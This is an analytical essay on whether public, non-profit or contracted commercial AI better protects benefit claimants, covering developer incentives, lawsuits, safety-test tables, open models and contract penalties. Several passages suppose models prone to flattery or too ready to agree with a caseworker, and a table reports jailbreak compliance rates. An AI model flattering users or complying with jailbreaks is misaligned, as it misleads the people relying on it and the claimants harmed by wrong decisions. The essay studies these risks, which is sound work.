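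These incentives come closest to a sensitive public use in health. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about them. The company says the service is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Keeping adverts out of health conversations removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still gains if reassuring answers bring people back. A hospital that buys a business licence sees no adverts, so these incentives affect it only to the extent that the developer trains one model for both the hospital and the public.

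US states are now asking courts to decide whether OpenAI took too little care. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. These are still allegations, but if OpenAI has to hand over internal documents, they could show whether staff weighed safety against growth, as the court's order in the nH Predict case might for UnitedHealth.

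### Release races and investors

Testing delays a release, and a rival may use the time to win customers. The *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers days to look for dangers in new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true, so the shorter time doesn't prove that the tests got worse. But OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 does let competitors' behavior affect its precautions, since it allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

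Investors add to this pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed for public offerings in June 2026, and shareholders who buy at a high price will expect fast growth to justify it. How much this will change is uncertain, since both companies already had private investors who hoped for the same growth. Listed companies also have to disclose lawsuits and other serious risks, which would give public buyers information they now lack. Public buyers should also ask how urgently a developer needs cash, as they should with companies owned by private equity firms.

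### Why a company might still be careful

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that governments and businesses tend to want more safety and security than consumers do, and that consumers often can't judge what they are getting. A bank that loses money when a model invents a figure will complain or switch supplier. A developer that earns most of its income from such customers has a good reason to reduce invented answers, which would also help a benefits agency using the same model.

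Pressure from business customers probably won't correct every fault that matters to a public agency. Businesses push developers to fix errors that cost them money, but a wrongful denial saves the agency money, so the agency has less incentive to complain. A developer could satisfy all its corporate customers with a model that is excellent at extracting dates from medical letters but too ready to agree with a caseworker.

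Anthropic has sometimes given up sales or time for safety. According to CNAS, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in April 2026 after the model found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

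The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic in the meantime. For a benefits agency, how the company uses the six weeks matters more. Improving how a model behaves during that time could make it noticeably better for the agency, even if the delay barely slows the industry.

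Companies could slow down more easily if their rivals did the same, but agreeing to do so is legally risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one. CNAS recommends that the government spell out when companies may coordinate on safety. Until it does, a cautious company must either pause alone or risk a similar lawsuit.

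### Whether legal form has restrained developers

OpenAI is the main test of whether a non-profit can control a company that needs a lot of capital. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a commercial arm in 2019 that capped investors' returns. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't use it without losing most of the company's staff.

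In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is a stronger duty than most companies have, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the directors followed it in a particular decision. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, non-profit status depends on a restraint on profit, which OpenAI loosened as its need for capital grew.

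Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which limits the protection it offers. The training delay fits the trust's purpose, but Amodei's announcement doesn't show that the trustees were involved. The public benefit form is also easy to abandon. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had given up the status in 2024 without announcing it.

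Comparative ratings offer limited evidence about the effect of legal form. For its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on 33 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire. Outside experts then graded each developer. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta Ds, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek Fs. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusual structures, came first, but Google DeepMind, part of an ordinary company, was close behind. With only seven developers, the effect of legal form can't be separated from the effects of leadership, money or country. The grades also mostly reflect policies and disclosures, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more, even if its models behave no better. The index didn't cover any of the public or non-profit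 developers discussed below.

### Three models built without a profit motive

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. The Allen Institute develops Olmo. SEA-LION comes from AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, and specialises in the languages of Southeast Asia. Anyone can download all three models.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The figures for Apertus come from *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), those for Olmo from Ettinger and colleagues, and those for SEA-LION from *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026).

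| | Apertus 1.0 | Olmo 3 | SEA-LION v4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 8 billion and 70 billion | 7 billion and 32 billion | 30 billion and 120 billion |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages | About 6 trillion tokens | 150 billion (smaller model) and 33.5 billion (larger), added to Nvidia's models |
| Processor hours | About 6 million for the larger model | About 1.4 million for the larger model | About 13,000 for both |
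| Cost at $2 an hour | $12 million | $2.75 million | $26,000 |

Ettinger and colleagues price Olmo's training at $2 per processor-hour. Applying that price to the other two models gives only a rough comparison, because they used different chips. The costs also leave out salaries and many failed experiments. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the Apertus run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 processors, which comes to nearly $18 million at the same price. That is still far below the $100 million that Schneier and Sanders gave in 2023 as the cost of training a competitive model.

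SEA-LION is so cheap because Nvidia paid for most of the training. AI Singapore started from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, used a larger Nvidia model as a teacher to correct their answers, and merged the results with Nvidia's own versions. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Apertus as the models used for earlier versions. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud provided technical support for the Qwen version, which was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. This added about 0.3% to the 36 trillion tokens Qwen had already been trained on.

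SEA-LION therefore tests a public body's ability to adapt a commercial model more than its ability to build one. If Nvidia's training made its models prone to flattery, SEA-LION could pick up some of that habit from the teacher's corrections. The approach still lets Singapore improve performance in languages that companies neglect. On AI Singapore's own benchmark, the larger model's average across seven languages rose from 49 to 63, and its score in Burmese rose from 5 to 31. This supports Mozilla's argument that a commercial industry leaves less profitable needs unmet.

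### How the models did on safety tests

The most useful comparison comes from the Apertus developers, who ran the same tests on 20 downloadable models. One test, HarmBench, measures how often a model complies with requests for help with crimes, weapons and harassment. Some requests are direct, and others use jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around a model's refusals. Another test, BBQ, uses questions designed to draw out stereotypes, such as which of two people committed an offence when the text doesn't contain the answer.

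| Model | Developer | Complied with direct requests | Complied with jailbreaks | BBQ score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 10.3% | 36.2% | 67.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | US non-profit | 9.7% | 25.1% | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7% | 41.6% | 72.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1% | 53.5% | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | 11.6% | 12.1% | 78.4 |

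The public and non-profit models refused direct requests more often than Meta's and Google's did. But Alibaba's model refused them about as often, resisted jailbreaks much better and had the best score for bias. Among the public and non-profit models, overall compliance ranged from 5% for Stanford University's Marin to 45% for Teuken, which a publicly funded German project developed. The companies' models ranged from 11% to 51%. Even at the Allen Institute, the larger OLMo 2 model complied with 22.5% of requests and the smaller one with 10.7%. Whether a developer seeks profit therefore barely helps predict these scores. The list also includes none of the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, so it can't be used to compare public models with those.

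Apertus is weak against jailbreaks partly because Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to pursue resistance to them. They reasoned that anyone who downloads an open model can train its refusals away, and they left that protection to whoever runs the model. They advise against using Apertus without extensive further adaptation and testing for the intended use. Their reasoning is sound for determined attackers, but a benefits agency that chose Apertus would have to pay for protections that some commercial developers build in.

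The Swiss developers also tested things that a company has less reason to prioritise. Apertus's safety scores on requests about crime were similar in 12 languages, from 38 to 44 on a scale where lower is better, so at least it wasn't much less safe outside English. The developers also tried to stop the model from memorising its training text by not training it to predict some of the words. To test this, they inserted passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times each. Afterwards, the model reproduced them no more closely than passages it had never seen. The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 passages, all famous ones from sources such as Shakespeare and the Bible, which also appeared elsewhere in the training data in slightly different forms. Memorisation matters to a public agency because a model that memorises web pages can repeat personal details from them.

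SEA-LION's results are more mixed. Its safety test measures whether a model can recognise culturally inappropriate requests and answers, on a scale where zero is no better than guessing. The larger version improved on the Nvidia model it started from in Tamil (0 to 66) and Malay (21 to 35), but got worse in Indonesian (55 to 49) and Filipino (45 to 42). The smaller version got worse in Indonesian, Malay and Thai, and stayed at zero in Burmese and Tamil. Recognising a harmful request is easier than responding to it well, so these scores are only indirect evidence of how the model behaves.

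Neither HarmBench nor the Singapore test measures whether a model reads a file accurately and indicates when something is missing, which is what a claimant most needs. The Zurich agency Liip tested something similar when it tried Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that version 1.5, released in July 2026, was more likely than the first version to decline to answer when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models in keeping every part of an answer faithful to its sources, which Liip considers the most important test. Liip had not yet used Apertus in any client project.

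### The gap in ability

A less capable model makes more mistakes, whatever its developer's motives. An engineer at the Swiss firm Artificialy told Ibrahim that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best US models when it came out in September 2025. Ettinger and colleagues' comparison shows that non-profit status doesn't explain this lag.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
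| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 0.1% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 27.9% | 57.5% | 67.3% |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 70.4% | 93.8% | 86.5% |

Olmo, with less than half of Apertus's parameters, roughly matched Alibaba's model of the same size. Much of the difference between Olmo and Apertus comes from training to reason step by step, which the Allen Institute gave Olmo 3.1 and the Swiss team added to Apertus only in version 1.5. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that openness also puts a developer at a disadvantage, because one that publishes its data can't use some of the data its rivals use.

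Meanwhile, the leading models have moved much further ahead. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), one of the Swiss project's leaders says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

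Many public tasks don't need a frontier model. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive administrative documents in-house, and Artificialy, a company that works with the model, says it often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. Reading a disability claim is harder, because the software has to connect medical evidence with detailed rules. If a commercial model wrongly recommended refusing 30 of 1,000 eligible claimants and a public model 60, the public developer's better motives would do little to help the additional 30 claimants.

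### What openness adds

Openness makes a model easier to inspect. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo's training data, code and intermediate versions, so researchers can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the text it may have learned from. If Olmo made errors in interpreting a type of medical evidence, they could check whether the training data contained the same mistake, whereas with a closed model they would have to ask the developer.

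But even developers committed to openness don't disclose everything. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the official summary of Apertus's training data a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The summary disclosed that the developers had used web crawlers but not how, and that part scored 2% for transparency. The developers had also not yet published benchmark results when they released version 1.5, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. A public agency that adopted the model that week could therefore have downloaded all of it without knowing how safely it behaved.

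Public accountability doesn't guarantee that information either. Singapore launched the programme behind SEA-LION in 2023 with S$70 million (about US$51 million). In February 2026, a member of parliament asked which measures the government used to judge the programme's progress. In reply, the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) mentioned skills gained and organisations that had used the models, such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore, but gave no figures on performance or safety.

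The most practical advantage of a downloadable model for the benefits agency is that nobody else can change it. The agency can keep running the version it tested, and if a claimant disputes a refusal two years later, an expert can run the same file through the same model. Llama and Qwen can also be downloaded, although their developers are companies. A developer that sells access only over the internet can withdraw or alter a version, so the agency would need a contract that guarantees notice of changes and access to the old version.

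## Correcting a commercial supplier by contract, liability and regulation

An agency can write many protections into a contract besides notice of changes to a model. If the director can, at a reasonable cost, keep the company from profiting by carelessness, claimants' safety is no longer a reason to choose public provision, although there may be others.

US federal agencies have a template in two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers the use of AI, and the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) covers its purchase. They don't bind a state or foreign benefits agency, but its director could copy from them.

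### Payment terms and penalties

Suppose the agency accepts savings-share payment and relies on audits to keep the company honest. In the WISeR example, a denial that stood earned the company $2,375. If auditors recheck a random 5% of denials and recognise every wrongful one, a penalty removes the gain only when

0.05 × penalty > $2,375

so it must exceed $47,500 per case caught. If the company also has to return its $2,375, that counts towards the total.

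This penalty is a minimum, because it assumes the company knows that the denial is wrong. The most tempting cases are probably doubtful ones. If the company thinks there is an even chance that an auditor would disagree with a denial, it expects to pay the penalty only 2.5% of the time, so the penalty has to be twice as large.

| Share of denials audited | Penalty needed if the denial is certainly wrong | Penalty needed if there is an even chance that it's wrong |
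| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $47,500 | $95,000 |
| 20% | $11,875 | $23,750 |
| 50% | $4,750 | $9,500 |

More auditing allows smaller penalties but costs more. At $150 per recheck, auditing 5% of 10,000 denials costs $75,000, and auditing half of them costs $750,000.

Very large penalties may also fail in practice. American courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the loss they are supposed to cover, so the agency might need a statute to authorize them. A single software fault can also cause many errors. If one caused 2,000 wrongful denials, a 5% sample would include about 100 of them, and the penalties would total $4.75 million. They would deter a company without that much money less than the calculation implies, and a careful foundation might decide not to bid.

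A flat fee per review pays the company the same for an approval as for a denial, so no penalty is needed to remove the gain from denying. But the company can still profit by hurrying. Suppose the fee is $150, a careful review costs the company $100 and a hurried one costs $25. Hurrying then earns an extra $75 per review. If it also raises the chance of a wrong decision by 10 percentage points, and auditors recheck 5% of all decisions, the penalty per error caught must exceed 75 ÷ (0.05 × 0.10) = $15,000 to deter it. That is still large, but it's about a third of the figure for savings-share payment, and at least some of the errors would favour claimants. So the director should probably refuse savings-share payment and use audits to deal with hurried reviews.

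### Acceptance tests on local claims

With an acceptance test, the agency can enforce accuracy on the local population by withholding payment until the software passes. Suppose the contract allows the software to refuse at most 5% of eligible claimants. An independent assessor runs it on 1,000 old claims that experienced caseworkers have confirmed as eligible, and it refuses 30. The true rate is probably between 2% and 4%, so the software passes. If confirming each claim costs $100, the test costs about $100,000, or 5% of one year's fee on a $2 million contract.

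The purchasing memo requires agencies to use their own data in independent evaluations. The data should resemble the cases the system will handle, and the supplier shouldn't have access to it. Suppliers must provide the access and time the evaluation needs. But the memo lets agencies leave the testing to the supplier "when most appropriate", as long as they monitor it closely and get detailed results. The memo on use likewise lets an agency that can't see the code or model send its test data to the supplier and receive the results. A supplier that has seen the test claims can train on them, so the director should avoid sending them. The agency can instead keep the data on its own computers and query the software from there.

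The assessor needs protection from pressure by both the company and the agency. If the company chooses and pays the assessor, a harsh report may lose the assessor its next job. An agency eager to save money might also prefer a lenient report. Paying a fixed fee from a separate budget and requiring the result to be published would reduce both problems. For a large contract, a randomised comparison like the Swedish mammography trial would be even better, because it tests the software and the caseworkers together.

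### Disclosure, audits and error reports

Audit rights can make the quality of explanations enforceable. An assessor who can see which facts changed the software's recommendation can check whether a refusal letter gives the real reason. With data on outcomes, ethnicity and disability, the assessor can also measure errors by group.

Companies often resist by claiming trade secrecy, as the maker of COMPAS did. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, proposed a standard contract clause on large language models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements. A director could instead let the assessor inspect the secret parts under a confidentiality agreement. This would keep the secrets from competitors, but a claimant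 would still have to trust the assessor.

The purchasing memo bars contracts that stop an agency from sharing a supplier's test results internally. It doesn't protect publication, so an agency could know about a fault that claimants' lawyers never hear of. Some deals may not go through a tender. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, British officials describe their partnerships with AI suppliers as "collaborations", not "procurement". An agency that treats a deal this way may lose the competition and standard terms of a tender.

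Monitoring duties address any decline in a system's accuracy after launch. The purchasing memo requires contracts to let agencies evaluate systems regularly, for example every three or six months. It only encourages agencies to make suppliers monitor performance, correct unacceptable behaviour, and either test new versions before release or return to an old version if a new one fails. A benefits agency should make all of these duties compulsory.

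The company should also have to report faults it learns of elsewhere. If a customer in another state discovers that the software misreads a disability form, the company could warn every agency the same day. A company that discovers a serious fault might do better to keep quiet if reporting it would bring a penalty, so the contract could waive the penalty for any fault the company reports before the auditors find it, as long as it repairs the fault and identifies the affected claims.

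### Compensation and liability

Compensation makes the supplier pay for harm that falls on people outside the contract. In the earlier example, the company saved $10,000 a month by dropping rechecks that would have caught a fault affecting 20 claimants a month. If it owed each of them more than $500, it would lose money by dropping the rechecks. But if only a quarter of the wrongful refusals came to light, compensation would have to exceed $2,000 for each of those to have the same effect.

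If the company pays only claimants who win appeals, it gains from making appeals difficult. The agency should also pay people whose wrongly decided cases the auditors find, and reopen every claim that the same fault could have affected. The contract can give claimants the right to enforce the compensation clause. It should also say that a caseworker's approval doesn't excuse the company, since otherwise the company can blame the caseworker for following its recommendation. In return, the company could reasonably ask not to pay when the agency gave it a wrong record.

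Ordinary liability law probably won't protect welfare claimants who lose payments. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not lost benefit payments on their own. It could help a patient injured by faulty medical software, but not someone who went three months without a disability payment. A clause in the agency's contract with the supplier may help that person more.

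### The right to leave

No contract can anticipate every problem, so the agency needs to be able to replace the company. Suppose the company neglects the system, costing the agency and its claimants $1 million a year for the three years left on the contract. The agency will stay if switching costs $5 million, but if switching costs $2 million it can leave, which gives the company a reason to improve first.

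The purchasing memo requires protection against dependence on one supplier. Suitable terms cover knowledge transfer, moving data and models to another system, rights to code written under the contract, and clear pricing. Contracts must also permanently forbid the supplier to train commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without consent. These terms might have made Michigan less dependent on Deloitte. The director could test the promise that data can be moved each year by asking another team to load the exported records and process a sample of claims.

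### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act treats software that judges eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The supplier must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and documentation, allow for human oversight, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. A public body that uses the software must assess the effects on people's rights, and an affected person can ask how the system contributed to a decision. But suppliers of most such systems assess their own compliance, so the Act doesn't replace an independent test.

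These duties don't apply yet, and the EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules for uses such as benefits and justice start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, including many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Until the rest are published, a buyer can't simply require compliance with a European standard on accuracy or human oversight.

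In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and only delay solving the problem. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A claimant might object that it demands too little, but both have reason to dislike another year of uncertainty.

In the United States, the final GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It overrides conflicting terms of service and gives suppliers 72 hours to report a material violation, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. However, it applies only to products built on large language models, so it doesn't cover a conventional risk score such as COMPAS. Its main purpose is to protect government data, and a wrongful denial wouldn't by itself breach it. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, the clause does require "reasonable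 efforts" to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. An agency would have trouble proving that a supplier had made too little effort.

*States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that states are regulating coverage decisions more directly. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, October 2026) includes rules from California and Rhode Island. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision that care is medically unnecessary. This rules out fully automatic denials, but a hurried clinician can still accept whatever the software recommends. State laws generally can't govern Medicare coverage decisions, so they wouldn't have applied to WISeR or to UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict for Medicare Advantage members.

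A state can also act as a customer. In September 2026, Connecticut's comptroller announced AI rules for the health plans that cover state employees, and asked legislators to adopt similar ones for all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

### Whether agencies comply

The US memo on federal use of AI is the best test so far of whether such rules change behaviour. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, even if a person oversees them. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor harm and provide appeals, or stop using them. The memo exempts small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations.

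FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and some didn't respond. The table covers eight of the agencies, based on replies and published records.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on all 90 high-impact systems in use; withdrew or retired four others |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
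| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but hadn't finished the independent review |
| State | Gave no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact systems |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact systems in use as not high-impact |
| Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update |

Encouragingly, a deadline with a duty to stop seems to have led at least two departments to withdraw systems. Reclassification can also be legitimate, since Energy's two systems were Microsoft office assistants that may never have belonged on the list. But a completed form doesn't show that the tests were good or that anyone is safer. The gaps also matter for sensitive public uses, because Health and Human Services oversees Medicare and the Justice Department runs PATTERN.

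The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An agency that decides which of its own systems count as high-impact can avoid the rules by mistake or on purpose, and the memo gives the public no right to enforce them.

### Limits, and the same limits in-house

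Strict terms can drive bidders away. Will reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed improvements to the GSA clause but warned that parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the public market. The group has an interest in weaker terms, but a small agency does face this risk. If only one company bids, it can refuse the audit clause. Agencies that bought together would have more bargaining power and could share the cost of an assessor.

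An agency also needs people who can assess the auditors' findings. Even the US Department of Defense, which reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, lacks some of the staff for this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, recommends that the department address workforce needs in its programme for responsible AI. A benefits agency is unlikely to find recruitment easier. Audits are also easy to cut when budgets tighten, because nobody immediately notices the errors they would have found.

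Supporters of public provision can fairly say that an agency with enough expertise to supervise a company might as well build the system itself. But an agency without that expertise would be no safer with its own system, because it would need the same local tests, group checks and rechecks. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that auditors get answers. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) describes an 18-month audit of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, in which four federal agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two didn't engage with GAO.

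The director should therefore add the cost of checking to both offers. Suppose the company charges $2 million a year, contract specialists cost $280,000, and the acceptance test and monthly rechecks cost $220,000 in the first year, for a total of $2.5 million. If the agency's own team would cost $2.8 million including its specialists, independent testing would bring that total to $3.02 million. Public provision would then cost $520,000 more in the first year, even after counting the cost of supervising the company. The agency would need another reason to choose it, such as the company's refusal to accept the tests, the audits or the agency's right to leave.

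## Choosing a form of public provision

If the company refuses the tests, the audits or the agency's right to leave, the director has to consider the alternatives. The agency could write a narrow tool itself, commission the university foundation, or run a freely downloadable model on public computers. Other forms are up to a government, which could train a national model, set up a public competitor to the AI companies, take over a laboratory or become a shareholder. A shareholding isn't strictly public provision, since the company still builds and runs the system, but it drew a lot of attention in Washington in 2026.

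| Form | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves | Rough cost | What the public body must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tool built in-house | An owner's gain from skipping checks | Savings targets, and reluctance to admit mistakes | A few million dollars a year | Write, test and maintain software |
| Commissioned non-profit | Owners' claim on the surplus | Whatever the payment terms reward | Similar, plus supervision | Write a good contract and judge the work |
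| Publicly trained open model | Pleasing customers and advertisers | Chasing high benchmark scores | Tens of millions of dollars | Run a supercomputer and a research team |
| Public hosting of open models | A seller's gain from changing or withdrawing a model | The original developer's training choices | About $1 million a year for one agency | Run servers and keep them secure |
| Public option | The same as a publicly trained model, and perhaps some carelessness among rivals | Pressure to attract users and please ministers | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Keep pace with companies every year |
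| Nationalised laboratory | Investors' demand for growth | The government's own interests | Billions of dollars a year | Keep the researchers |
| Public shareholding | None | Profit, which the state now shares | Nothing, if companies give the shares | Keep its shares from influencing its regulators |

The costs are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The forms differ mainly in how much of the technology the public body takes on. Sitaraman and Pascal divide the AI supply chain into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. A public body building an in-house claims tool needs to take on only the application, while a public option might involve all four layers.

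### How public provision might make a system safer

The best-supported reason to expect public provision to protect care is that no owner gains from cutting it. Stockholm's ambulances and the American veterans' hospitals are evidence for this, although neither case involved software. The protection fails if someone else gains instead, as the Australian government did when Robodebt raised money for its budget. An in-house tool is therefore safer than a company's only if the ministry hasn't already budgeted for the savings.

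Public bodies can also open a system to inspection. The US Justice Department's scoring guide for PATTERN lets a prisoner find a clerk's error, which Eric Loomis couldn't do with COMPAS. But the Dutch government kept SyRI secret, and a company can agree to publish its rules. Publishing a model isn't always enough. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies train most of the powerful open models and mostly don't give details of the training data. Outsiders can run such a model and watch what it does, but they can't trace why it behaves that way.

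Sitaraman and Pascal expect a "more affordable mission-driven staff" to build systems in the public interest. Lockwood calls this "patently absurd", because nobody at the leading laboratories is affordable by a taxpayer's standards. Lockwood expects governments to keep losing specialists until they offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. There is also little evidence on whether mission-driven staff would make the systems safer. None of the comparisons of hospitals, benefit systems or risk scores measured whether more idealistic staff make fewer wrongful decisions, and many of the officials who ran Robodebt presumably believed in public service.

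A public system could also act as a benchmark that private sellers have to beat. NEWS2, the free warning score, predicted deterioration better than Epic's commercial index at the Yale hospitals, but that comparison can put pressure on Epic only if hospitals make it before they buy. The benchmark also has to be good. Suppose a public claims tool refuses 60 eligible claimants in 1,000, and a company's tool would refuse 30 with careful local testing and 50 without it. The company can skip the testing and still beat the public tool. If the public tool refused only 40, the company would have to do the testing to beat it.

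A public body that builds its own systems may also learn to buy them well. Without that knowledge it can end up paying more, as Michigan did when it paid Deloitte an extra $50 million, partly because its own staff couldn't run the system. Hospitals that build their own models are also more likely to test models for accuracy and bias, although they may have had better staff to begin with. Sitaraman and Pascal add that companies would try harder to keep prices down and deliver on time if they knew the government could do the work itself. Lockwood doubts this, because AI companies have plenty of other customers and can ignore a difficult one. Lockwood is probably right about companies that build supercomputers. But a seller of claims software has few customers except benefit agencies, so an agency that could credibly build its own tool would have a better chance of getting the audit clause it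 wants.

### Building, commissioning and hosting

Many objections to public AI apply only weakly to a narrow tool. Lockwood's main objection about cost is that most of the money would go on duplicating data centres and models rather than on applications that solve public problems. The agency can write the application without duplicating either. It could turn the benefit rules into ordinary code that anyone can read, and use a small model only to extract dates and diagnoses from medical letters. According to an OECD.AI article on its proposals, the Bertelsmann Stiftung white paper recommends small models of this kind for public services so that limited money and computing power can go to specific needs.

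Staffing is still a risk. If each of six specialists has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The agency can cope with a departure if two people understand every part of the tool, but not if the person who leaves is the only one who understands the disability rules.

Commissioning a non-profit can ease the staffing problem, because a non-profit isn't tied to civil-service pay. The United States already runs some of its largest computers this way. Lockwood gives the example of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the government owns and UT-Battelle, a non-profit partnership, operates. The agency would have to pay the non-profit a flat fee, since a share of savings would again reward wrongful denials. The agency should also own the code and the test records, so that the non-profit can't keep them if it later becomes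 a for-profit company.

Training a model is a much bigger step. Spain's Alia project offers open models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. Cominassi and Bani, in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, say it proves that public investment can produce such models. They also warn that a taxpayer-funded model can still be closed and impossible to audit, and that someone has to decide what it is for. A benefits agency that adopted Alia would still have most of the work to do, because it would have to adapt the model to its country's disability rules and to how claimants write.

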